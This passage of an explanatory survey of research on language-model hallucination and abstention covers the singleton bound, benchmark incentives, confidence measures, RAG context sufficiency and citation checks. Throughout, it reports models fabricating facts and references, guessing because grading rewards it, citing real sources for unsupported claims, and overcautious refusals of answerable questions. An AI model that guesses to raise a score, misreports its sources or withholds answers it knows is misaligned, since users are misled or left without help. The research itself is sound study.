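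The pretraining half of the argument assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so the model can't be copying its errors from that text. It also assumes that pretraining makes the model calibrated in a weak sense, meaning that the statements to which the model gives more than some threshold probability make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. If the shares differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have done that. The remaining difference between the shares is δ.

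The next step turns writing into a yes-or-no task. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set that are errors, with |V| and |E| statements in them. Anyone can use the model to classify a statement by calling it valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

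share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 × (share of statements it misclassifies) − |V|/|E| − δ

If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it has no basis for giving the true ones extra probability. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so most of the birthdays it writes will be false.

The argument then relies on facts that nobody could work out from a pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from other people's. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

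The last ingredient is an estimate of how many such facts the training text lacks. It uses a method due to Alan Turing. Suppose you read 100 mentions of birthdays, and 20 of them concern people whose birthday comes up only that once. If so many people have appeared just once, there are probably many more who haven't appeared yet, and the chance that the next mention concerns a new person is about 20%. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. With N training examples, the theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

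error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That is nearly right for a very large collection. With a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, which leaves a guaranteed minimum of 19% if δ is zero. With a million, the third term alone is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%.

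The errors in this bound come from birthdays the model never saw. The birthdays it saw once, which it may well memorise, are used only to estimate how many it never saw. The theorem does not apply directly to questions about Korvalin, because it covers only questions with one right answer besides abstaining.

### How far the bound reaches

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can easily splice two true statements into a false one, such as by crediting a film to another film's director. As the share of facts seen exactly once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from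 about 0 to about 50%.

That slope is half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest, but it doesn't contradict the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose with the singleton rate in these experiments. Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, which supports the claim that errors and calibration are linked. They report a positive relationship between seen-once facts and hallucination in fine-tuned language models too. The initials and affiliations of the paper's listed reviewers match two of the theory's authors, so the review may not have been very sceptical.

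The theory deals less well with the little-cited sediment paper. Publications tend to be mentioned several times, on the author's web page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear exactly once. The bound therefore predicts few errors, yet invented references are among the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the error rate can be higher than a lower bound, and suggest that a neural network is just a less reliable store than a database of titles. That is plausible, and it fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often can't recall facts they have encoded, but it means the singleton bound doesn't explain errors about such papers.

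The bound also covers only pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues don't think fabrication is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. By the first inequality, it would have to be miscalibrated in the sense measured by δ, which compares how often a model writes certain statements with how often people write them. A model that often abstains writes differently from people, but it could still state its confidence accurately when asked.

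### When a guess pays

The second half of the argument is meant to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, any guess with some chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The answer is apparently the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answered rather than abstaining, which would have been the best policy for them in an exam with no penalty for errors.

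They propose to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels, and what remains is p > t. So the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3. (The 2025 version gives 2 by mistake.)

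For Tavorim's birth year, *p* is 0.1. For Korvalin's it is 0, because she has no birth year.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, guessing Tavorim's year | Expected score, guessing Korvalin's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.80 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −3 |
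| 0.90 | 9 | −8.00 | −9 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing Tavorim's year gains a tenth of a point on average. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same guess, which is right a tenth of the time, loses 0.8 points on average. Artificial Analysis's net score uses the same penalty. "She was born in the 1950s" would be a true and useful answer, but it gets no points if the grader accepts only a year.

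### Whether scoring shapes models

Grading can explain why models guess only if it is also true that most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and that developers select models by their benchmark scores.

There is good evidence that benchmarks encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

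The evidence for the second is more mixed. Kalai and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data and methods. Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, is partly evidence against it. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
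|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When neither model gets an instruction, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. This shows that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over abstaining. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a model that abstains.

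The last row shows how GPT-5-mini handles half-known facts. When instructed to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100, getting about 6 more right and 56 more wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, close to the odds for Tavorim's birth year. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. So it had abstained mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right, though it would have guessed some of them correctly. A test with invented names couldn't have revealed this trade-off, because every extra guess there would have been wrong.

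### The incentive applies to invented names too

If grading were the whole explanation, models should guess about Korvalin too. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess about her and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model certain that she didn't exist would have no reason to prefer either. A model that thought there was even a slight chance she was real would do better to guess.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is always best under right-or-wrong grading, but their proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention is right, so it doesn't cover questions about invented people. This limit is consistent with their aim, which is to explain why models guess and not why they sometimes abstain. Right-or-wrong grading alone can't explain why many models decline to answer questions about invented names, or why Fan and colleagues found that they did so more often than for obscure real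 ones.

A small penalty for wrong answers could explain why a model guesses about one person but not the other. In the table, a threshold of 0.05 makes it worth guessing Tavorim's birth year but not Korvalin's. This is close to the pattern Fan and colleagues describe when they use the incentive argument. The explanation works only if the threshold is between the model's confidence levels for the two people. At a threshold of 0.5, the model should decline to guess either year.

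Such a threshold may have arisen without anyone setting it deliberately. Benchmarks built on invented names reward a model for declining unfamiliar names, while ordinary benchmarks reward it for guessing about real people. A developer aiming for high scores on both would want a model that declines Korvalin and guesses about Tavorim. Training a model to decline questions it can't answer could have a similar effect, and so could the default toward declining that Anthropic's researchers described. These explanations are compatible, since training might produce the default, but the scores alone can't show which of them apply.

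### How models respond to a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice, compare the answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The prompts did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Right, with the check | Wrong | Wrong, with the check |
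|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The check should work well on a birth year that a model picks at random, because two random picks from a decade agree only a tenth of the time. It should work badly if the model gives the same wrong answer, such as "Delft", both times. GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces for basketball players are probably errors of this second kind, because they came from a small set of big cities.

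Kalai and colleagues then put the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored better than when the same penalty applied but the prompt didn't mention it. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. The models can therefore adjust how readily they guess, at least somewhat, without any new knowledge.

The four models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They answered questions they were too unlikely to get right, given the penalty. Because SimpleQA asks about real facts, this is direct evidence of overconfidence about things a model might know. It doesn't show which facts the models were most overconfident about, or whether those facts were obscure.

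### Confidence and popularity

Ni and colleagues also measured internal confidence on their questions about films, songs and basketball players. Their measure is the average probability that the model gave to each token of its answer:

c = (1/T) × [P(g₁) + P(g₂ | g₁) + … + P(g_T | all earlier tokens)]

Here g₁ to g_T are the answer's T tokens. The average can overstate a model's confidence. Suppose the model gives a director's first name a probability of 0.2 and, once that name is written, gives each of the next two tokens 0.95. The average is 0.70, but the probability of the whole name is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.18.

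By this measure, the six models had an average confidence of 0.765 in their wrong answers, and their expected calibration error was 0.356. Ni and colleagues then compared confidence in wrong answers with three kinds of popularity. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the models for each kind, controlling for the other two.

| Questions | How well known the subject is | How well known the wrong answer is | How often the two appear together |
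|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Songs | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Basketball players | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, the subject's popularity had little effect on a model's confidence in a wrong answer, other things being equal. A model that named the wrong director was more confident if the film and that director appeared together in Wikipedia. A few real associations can therefore raise confidence in a wrong answer about a partly known film, whereas an invented film has no such associations.

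The basketball results don't fit this pattern. Players and cities rarely appear together in Wikipedia, so there was little variation to measure. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to the Qwen 2.5 series, and every subject was well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. The link between association and misplaced confidence was no weaker in larger Qwen models, but that doesn't establish whether current models have the same problem.

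When Ni and colleagues also used the popularity figures to correct the models' confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell to 0.254 and the calibration error fell to 0.050. Much of the overconfidence was therefore predictable from how well known the subject and the answer were.

Li and Shi found in 2026 that models' statements about their own knowledge also tend to follow popularity. Şenol and colleagues' combined score includes stated confidence too, but for invented subjects that part of the score can only reward low confidence.

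### Errors that rewording corrects

A confident wrong answer can hide knowledge that the model would have shown if the question had been worded differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, a paper from October 2026, sort errors on this basis. They rephrase each question up to 30 times without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If the model fails the original question, they give it one of three labels:

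- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variant gets the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant gets the right answer, and at least one response admits doubt or declines.
- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong, and none admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty, because a hedge warns the reader.

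They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on real trivia, first telling the models only to answer and then, in an added variant, inviting them to say "I don't know". The figures are percentages of the questions that received one of the three labels.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62 | 64 |
| Confabulation | 36 | 4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 32 |

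The invitation appears to turn nearly all confabulation into expressed uncertainty, much as the fabrication rates that Lu and colleagues reported for invented subjects fell to almost zero when the prompt offered the same option. But the labels exaggerate the effect. A question moves from confabulation to expressed uncertainty if the model hedges in just one of many responses, even if it confidently states a falsehood in all the others. The labels also hide any effect on semantic illusions, because a question keeps that label once any variant produces a correct answer, however often the model hedges.

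Seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed, on average, 50% of the confabulations that remained after the invitation, compared with 34% of those produced under the answer-only instructions. Methods that relied on the model's stated certainty did worst on confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt, while methods that read its internal state did best. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models contain better information about when to abstain than they use.

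It is less clear that a semantic illusion shows hidden knowledge, because one right answer among many attempts can be luck. Suppose a model knew only the decade of Tavorim's birth and guessed the year afresh each time, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Its chance of being right at least once would be 65% in ten variants (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 96% in 30. Kim and colleagues would then say that the model had access to the year. Models don't guess afresh every time, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, on a typical semantic illusion, Gemma seems to have answered only about 17% of the rephrasings correctly, and Llama about 13%. Calderon and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires a model to be right more than half the time, would reject most such cases.

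Questions about invented names can't produce semantic illusions, because there is no right answer for a rewording to recover. A model's errors about Korvalin can only be confabulations or expressed uncertainty, and inviting the model to say "I don't know" easily shifts responses between those two labels. In Kim and colleagues' results for real facts, however, more than 60% of failed questions were semantic illusions. A prompt that nearly eliminates fabrication about invented names could therefore leave many errors about real people in place.

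## Incomplete documents in the prompt

A document can also give a model partial information. Suppose a user pastes in a conference programme that lists a talk by Inês Tavorim on Portuguese estuaries, then asks where she works. The programme includes her name and field but not her employer. The model has some information about her even if her name never appeared in its training data. It would have the same amount of information about the invented Edda Korvalin if somebody added a talk by her to the programme.

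Software often chooses the documents instead of the user. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In *SoK*, a survey of RAG systems, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that the simplest ones search only once, so a model that receives an incomplete passage can't retrieve the rest. It has to abstain or fill the gap itself.

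### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define when documents are enough to answer a question. A question Q has sufficient context C if and only if

there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. If the programme wrongly lists Tavorim under Delft, the context is still sufficient, even though it leads to a false answer. Because the definition doesn't refer to the true answer, software can check for sufficiency as soon as a user asks a question, without being given the right answer.

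These cases come from the paper, with the wording of the question about Bob filled in:

| Question | Context | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. | No: it could be Paris, France, or Paris, Texas |
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris and took the train from there to Marseille. | Yes: no train runs from Texas to France |
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother was born in New York. | No |
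| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother is Alice, and all of Alice's children were born in New York. | Yes: the two facts together give the answer |
| What sport does Mia play? | Mia from New York plays basketball; Mia from California plays volleyball. | Yes: there is an answer whichever Mia the user means |

The first case doesn't fit the formal definition well, because "France" is surely a plausible answer. It fits better with an informal description in the same paper, which sets a stricter standard by requiring enough information for a "definitive" answer. By that standard, a model that answers "France" does so with insufficient context, although general knowledge about the two cities supports the answer and most readers would accept it. Answering with insufficient context is therefore not always fabrication.

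Joren and colleagues labeled cases automatically by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example and asking it to rate each question and its documents. Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler method, which checks whether the known right answer appears anywhere in the documents, matched on 81%.

### Abstention with and without documents

Joren and colleagues then tested the leading models of 2024 on three datasets. FreshQA has questions whose answers can change over time, along with web pages that people chose to support the answers. Musique questions require two to four linked facts, and HotpotQA questions are about Wikipedia articles. The rater judged the documents sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions and about 45% of the Musique questions.

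Models abstained less when they had documents. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

Joren and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that having any document makes a model more confident, but models should abstain less when they receive useful documents. The paper doesn't name the dataset behind these figures, but it is probably FreshQA, where Gemini also abstained on every question without documents. If so, a model that relied only on the documents should have abstained on about 23% of the questions. Gemini's rate was close to that, though it may have abstained on the wrong ones, and Claude abstained more than twice as often as it needed to.

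A fall in abstention is weak evidence of more fabrication. For example, when the prompt included documents, the small model Mistral 7B abstained on 12% of Musique questions, down from 30%. Its wrong answers also fell, from 64% to 59%, and its right answers rose from 7% to 29%.

Wrong answers given with insufficient documents are better evidence. Joren and colleagues report that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained on the three datasets, especially when a question required several facts. On the cases that people had labelled, the models abstained more often than they answered wrongly. The table gives percentages for the 52 cases with insufficient context.

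| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |

The sample is small, and the questions come from different datasets. Still, these models abstained at least half the time when a document didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

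### The cost of always declining

Joren and colleagues found that making a model decline every question with insufficient context would prevent many correct answers. On their three datasets, the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly.

Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since a model has an even chance on a yes-or-no question and a good chance when asked which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the model filled in a fact missing from the documents. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents identify Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but don't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which a model can easily infer. Models had also learned some answers in training, and the automatic rater mislabelled some cases.

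How many right answers a model loses by declining depends heavily on the questions, however. On the human-labelled cases with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so declining them all would have prevented about four errors for every right answer lost. The question about Tavorim's employer is probably more like these cases, because the weights are unlikely to contain what the programme leaves out.

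Joren and colleagues therefore propose combining sufficiency with the model's confidence. For some models, they get the confidence by sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether each is correct. For commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they ask for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then estimates the chance *p* that the answer is right. In simplified form:

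log[p / (1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 if a rater judges the documents sufficient and 0 if not. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ come from questions with known answers. The system gives the model's answer only if *p* is above a threshold that the developer chooses.

Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1, and the threshold is 0.6:

| Confidence | Documents sufficient? | p | Result |
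|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.69 | Answer |
| 0.60 | No | 0.45 | Abstain |
| 0.95 | No | 0.70 | Answer |

When the documents are insufficient, the model needs more confidence to answer, but it can still answer. In some test settings, combining sufficiency with confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where the regression gave sufficiency a weight of zero.

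Retraining worked less well. Joren and colleagues took 2,000 Musique examples, changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 whose documents were insufficient to answer the question, and trained Mistral 7B on the full set. Abstentions then fell from 12% to 2% of test questions, and wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. The other 1,600 examples may have taught the model to always answer.

### Removing or blurring one fact

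Newer tests start with a document that answers the question and then damage it. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that leading models had answered correctly from a Wikipedia passage. They had language models rewrite the question or passage in one of six ways, at one of three strengths, producing 1,600 test items. The mildest changes leave the question answerable, while the stronger ones should make a model decline to answer. An expert approved 93% of a sample of items.

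One kind of change removes a needed fact, such as a chief executive's name. Another makes the question and the passage differ in level of detail, as when the question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives only two people's salaries. The others introduce an ambiguity, a contradiction, a false premise or a request for an opinion.

Models had to either answer or decline with a code for the reason. When a fact was missing, they declined for the right reason 76–98% of the time. When the level of detail was wrong, the best model did so only 31.1% of the time. These results could be read as showing that models notice an obvious gap but fabricate when the passage contains something close to the answer.

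The scoring doesn't support that conclusion. Models often used the code for missing information on questions with the wrong level of detail. That counts as a failure, even though a model that declines for the wrong reason hasn't made anything up. The same tendency probably raised their scores on questions where a fact really was missing.

Two other measures count whether a model declined to answer, whatever reason it gave. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, although another figure in the paper implies up to 12%, and it declined 62.8% of those it should have answered. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's o4-mini were 21.5% and 17.8%. The answerable questions all had mild flaws, so some of GPT-4o's refusals may be reasonable. A model that remembered the deleted fact from training and gave it as the answer would be marked wrong, although it hadn't fabricated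 anything.

Models did worse on a second set of 1,506 items, in which each question comes with ten passages, at most five of them relevant. Claude 4 Sonnet declined for the right reason in 73.0% of cases with one passage and 36.1% with ten. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the ten-passage questions it should have declined. More passages may make a gap harder to notice, but the two sets also differ in their questions and kinds of answer, which may explain part of the drop.

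These results fit Şenol and colleagues' document tests, in which models mostly declined to answer only when the value was missing. A single document that simply lacks the value seems to be one of the easier cases for a model.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed its score on RefusalBench by less than one percentage point. Across the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. Later stages of training made Tülu, an open model, better at abstaining, except on questions with underspecified context.

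A reasoning model might detect that a fact is missing but assume a value for it and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a response identifies the missing condition and whether it abstains. A model that detects the missing information but still answers needs a different remedy from one that fails to detect it.

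### From no document to a nearly sufficient one

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, varied how much of the needed evidence a model received. They used difficult questions that require several steps of research, and tested four open models. Each model first answered from memory, and the researchers kept the questions it got wrong. They then asked again under four conditions:

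- **None:** no documents.
- **Unhelpful:** documents that are probably on the right topic but don't contain the answer.
- **Partial:** passages from documents that people had marked as evidence for the question, again without the answer.
- **Complete:** passages from all the evidence documents, including one with the answer.

The three sets of documents were about the same length. In most runs, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, presented either as the model's own statement or as something the user believed. The figures are the percentage of all responses in which the model abstained.

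| Model | None | Unhelpful | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2.0 | 41.8 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Gemma and Qwen abstained far more with unhelpful documents than with none. This may not contradict Joren and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the reverse, because the test used only questions on which the model had already guessed instead of abstaining when it had no documents. A low abstention rate in the first column is therefore expected. The prompts in that column also always included the earlier wrong answer, while a quarter of those in the other columns didn't.

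The comparison between unhelpful and partial documents is fairer. All four models abstained less with partial documents, which came closer to the answer, although Nemotron hardly ever abstained with either kind. Nguyen and colleagues' models, by contrast, leaned toward unsupported answers least often when only one of the supporting documents was missing.

Partial documents can help a model infer the right answer, so more answers don't necessarily mean more fabrication. The published totals allow only a rough comparison. With unhelpful documents, the models gave a definite answer in about 65% of responses, and nearly all of these answers were wrong. With partial documents, they did so in about 76% of responses, and at most 14% of all responses were right, so between 61% and 76% were wrong. That range includes the 65% for unhelpful documents, so the study doesn't settle whether partial documents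 lead to more fabrication than unhelpful ones. It does show that these models were usually wrong when a document contained related evidence but not the answer.

### Earlier answers as evidence

A model's own earlier answers also become part of the prompt. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it had unhelpful documents and no earlier answer in the conversation. When Pagadala and colleagues added its earlier wrong answer as a confident statement, Gemma abstained on 190 of those questions and repeated the wrong answer on 160. The documents were the same both times, so the earlier statement must account for most of the change, though the researchers ran each condition only once and some answers would have varied anyway.

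Complete documents largely prevented three of the models from repeating a confident wrong answer, which they did in at most 3% of responses. Nemotron did so in 27.5%, even though the prompt contained the right answer.

This may help to explain why, in the main part of HalluHard, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversation in every field except programming. Fan and colleagues start each conversation with one of 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

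Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. That supports the idea, but most of them didn't reappear. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer details, which would be harder to get right even after a perfect first answer. In programming, where rates fell, Fan and colleagues saw the conversations narrow to small, well-defined problems.

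### Real sources cited for details they don't contain

A search tool can find the right document without putting the needed passage in the prompt. Pagadala and colleagues let two of their models run their own searches and placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, with its title and a short preview. The models opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of these runs. In the other runs, they had seen that a relevant page existed but might not have read the passage with the answer.

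A model in that position can cite a real paper and make up its contents. HalluHard checks references and content separately, which shows how often this happens. A reference also fails if the citation gets the source's details wrong. The figures below are percentages of the claims checked on research questions. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate, assuming that both rates cover the same claims.

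| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Reference is good but content fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| The same, with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| The same, with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cite a real source for something the source doesn't support, but that share hardly changed for GPT-5.2. With search on, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims still had this problem, and a reader who checks only whether the cited papers exist would miss them.

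Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' limited access to papers explains part of the problem. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They could learn that a paper existed, and perhaps read its abstract, but not its methods or results. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to open. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from its choice of sources rather than from greater care in describing them.

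The automatic judge could download PDFs, so it sometimes had better access to a source than the model that cited it. But it worked from the most relevant extracts, up to about 1,500 words, so it could have missed a supporting sentence elsewhere in a long paper.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The judge's labels matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content, so its content figures are less certain. Even if every content disagreement were a supported claim that the judge had marked as unsupported, and the same error rate applied to GPT-5.2 with search, the model's content failure rate would only drop from 52% to about 40%, which is still several times its reference failure rate.

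A model can fail on content without fabricating a fact, for example by stating something true that it learned in training and citing the wrong source for it. The judge also rejects a claim if the source supports only part of it. In Fan and colleagues' example, a model describes SimpleQA as a set of challenging questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA is real, but its designers wanted questions whose answers don't change over time. The model would have passed without the words "and time-sensitive knowledge".

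## Abstaining on part of a question

Answering only the parts of a question that the model knows is harder than declining the whole question. Suppose a user asks for Edda Korvalin's field, employer and birth year. Korvalin doesn't exist, so "I have no record of her" is the right reply to all three parts. If the user asks the same about Inês Tavorim and the model knows only her field, it should give the field and decline the rest. The model can give or withhold each of the three details, and only one of the eight possible combinations matches what it knows.

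"I know of her, but not where she works" is a good, honest answer about a real scientist such as Tavorim, but a fabrication about an invented one such as Korvalin.

### Four answers about the same negotiations

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives an example in which a user asks how negotiations between countries A and B turned out. The model has learned that the talks took place and that A wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended.

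| Answer | What the model replies | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete abstention | It has no information about the outcome | It leaves out what the model knows about the talks |
| Fabrication | The talks led to a trade agreement that cut tariffs by 15% | The outcome is made up |
| Known part with the gap marked | The countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but it doesn't know the outcome | The user may find it unsatisfying |
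| Overcaution | It isn't certain about any aspect of the talks | It denies knowledge that the model has |

In this example, a model can answer honestly by saying what it doesn't know. Karpowicz uses the example to argue that every possible answer sacrifices something, but the only drawback of the honest answer is that users may prefer a confident, made-up one. His theorems don't rule it out. They show that, under certain conditions, a model that combines the contributions of its components ends up more confident than those contributions justify, and he notes that the resulting answer can still be correct.

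The example shows how easily a partial answer can claim too much. The model has learned that A *wanted* a trade agreement, but the reply states that both countries were negotiating one.

Overcaution can also come from the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a logic problem that GPT-5.4 nano solved in five steps when it had to give a definite answer. When "Unknown" was one of the options, it chose that and wrote that the facts didn't determine the answer. Inviting a model to say "I don't know" can discourage fabrication, but it can also keep the model from giving an answer it could have worked out.

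### What a two-way grader rewards

Many graders record only whether a model answered or abstained. *AbstentionBench* counts a response as an abstention if it avoids giving a direct answer, even if it answers part of the question. Another grader might count any substantive information as an answer.

| Answer about the negotiations | *AbstentionBench*'s rule | Any information counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
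| Complete abstention | Abstained | Abstained |
| Fabrication | Answered | Answered |
| Known part with the gap marked | Abstained | Answered |
| Overcaution | Abstained | Abstained |

The first rule gives the most useful reply the same credit as the two replies that contain no information for the user, and the second counts it as a failure, like the fabrication.

The score then depends on how the metric counts abstentions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate counts it as a right one. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy scores an abstention halfway between a wrong answer and a right one.

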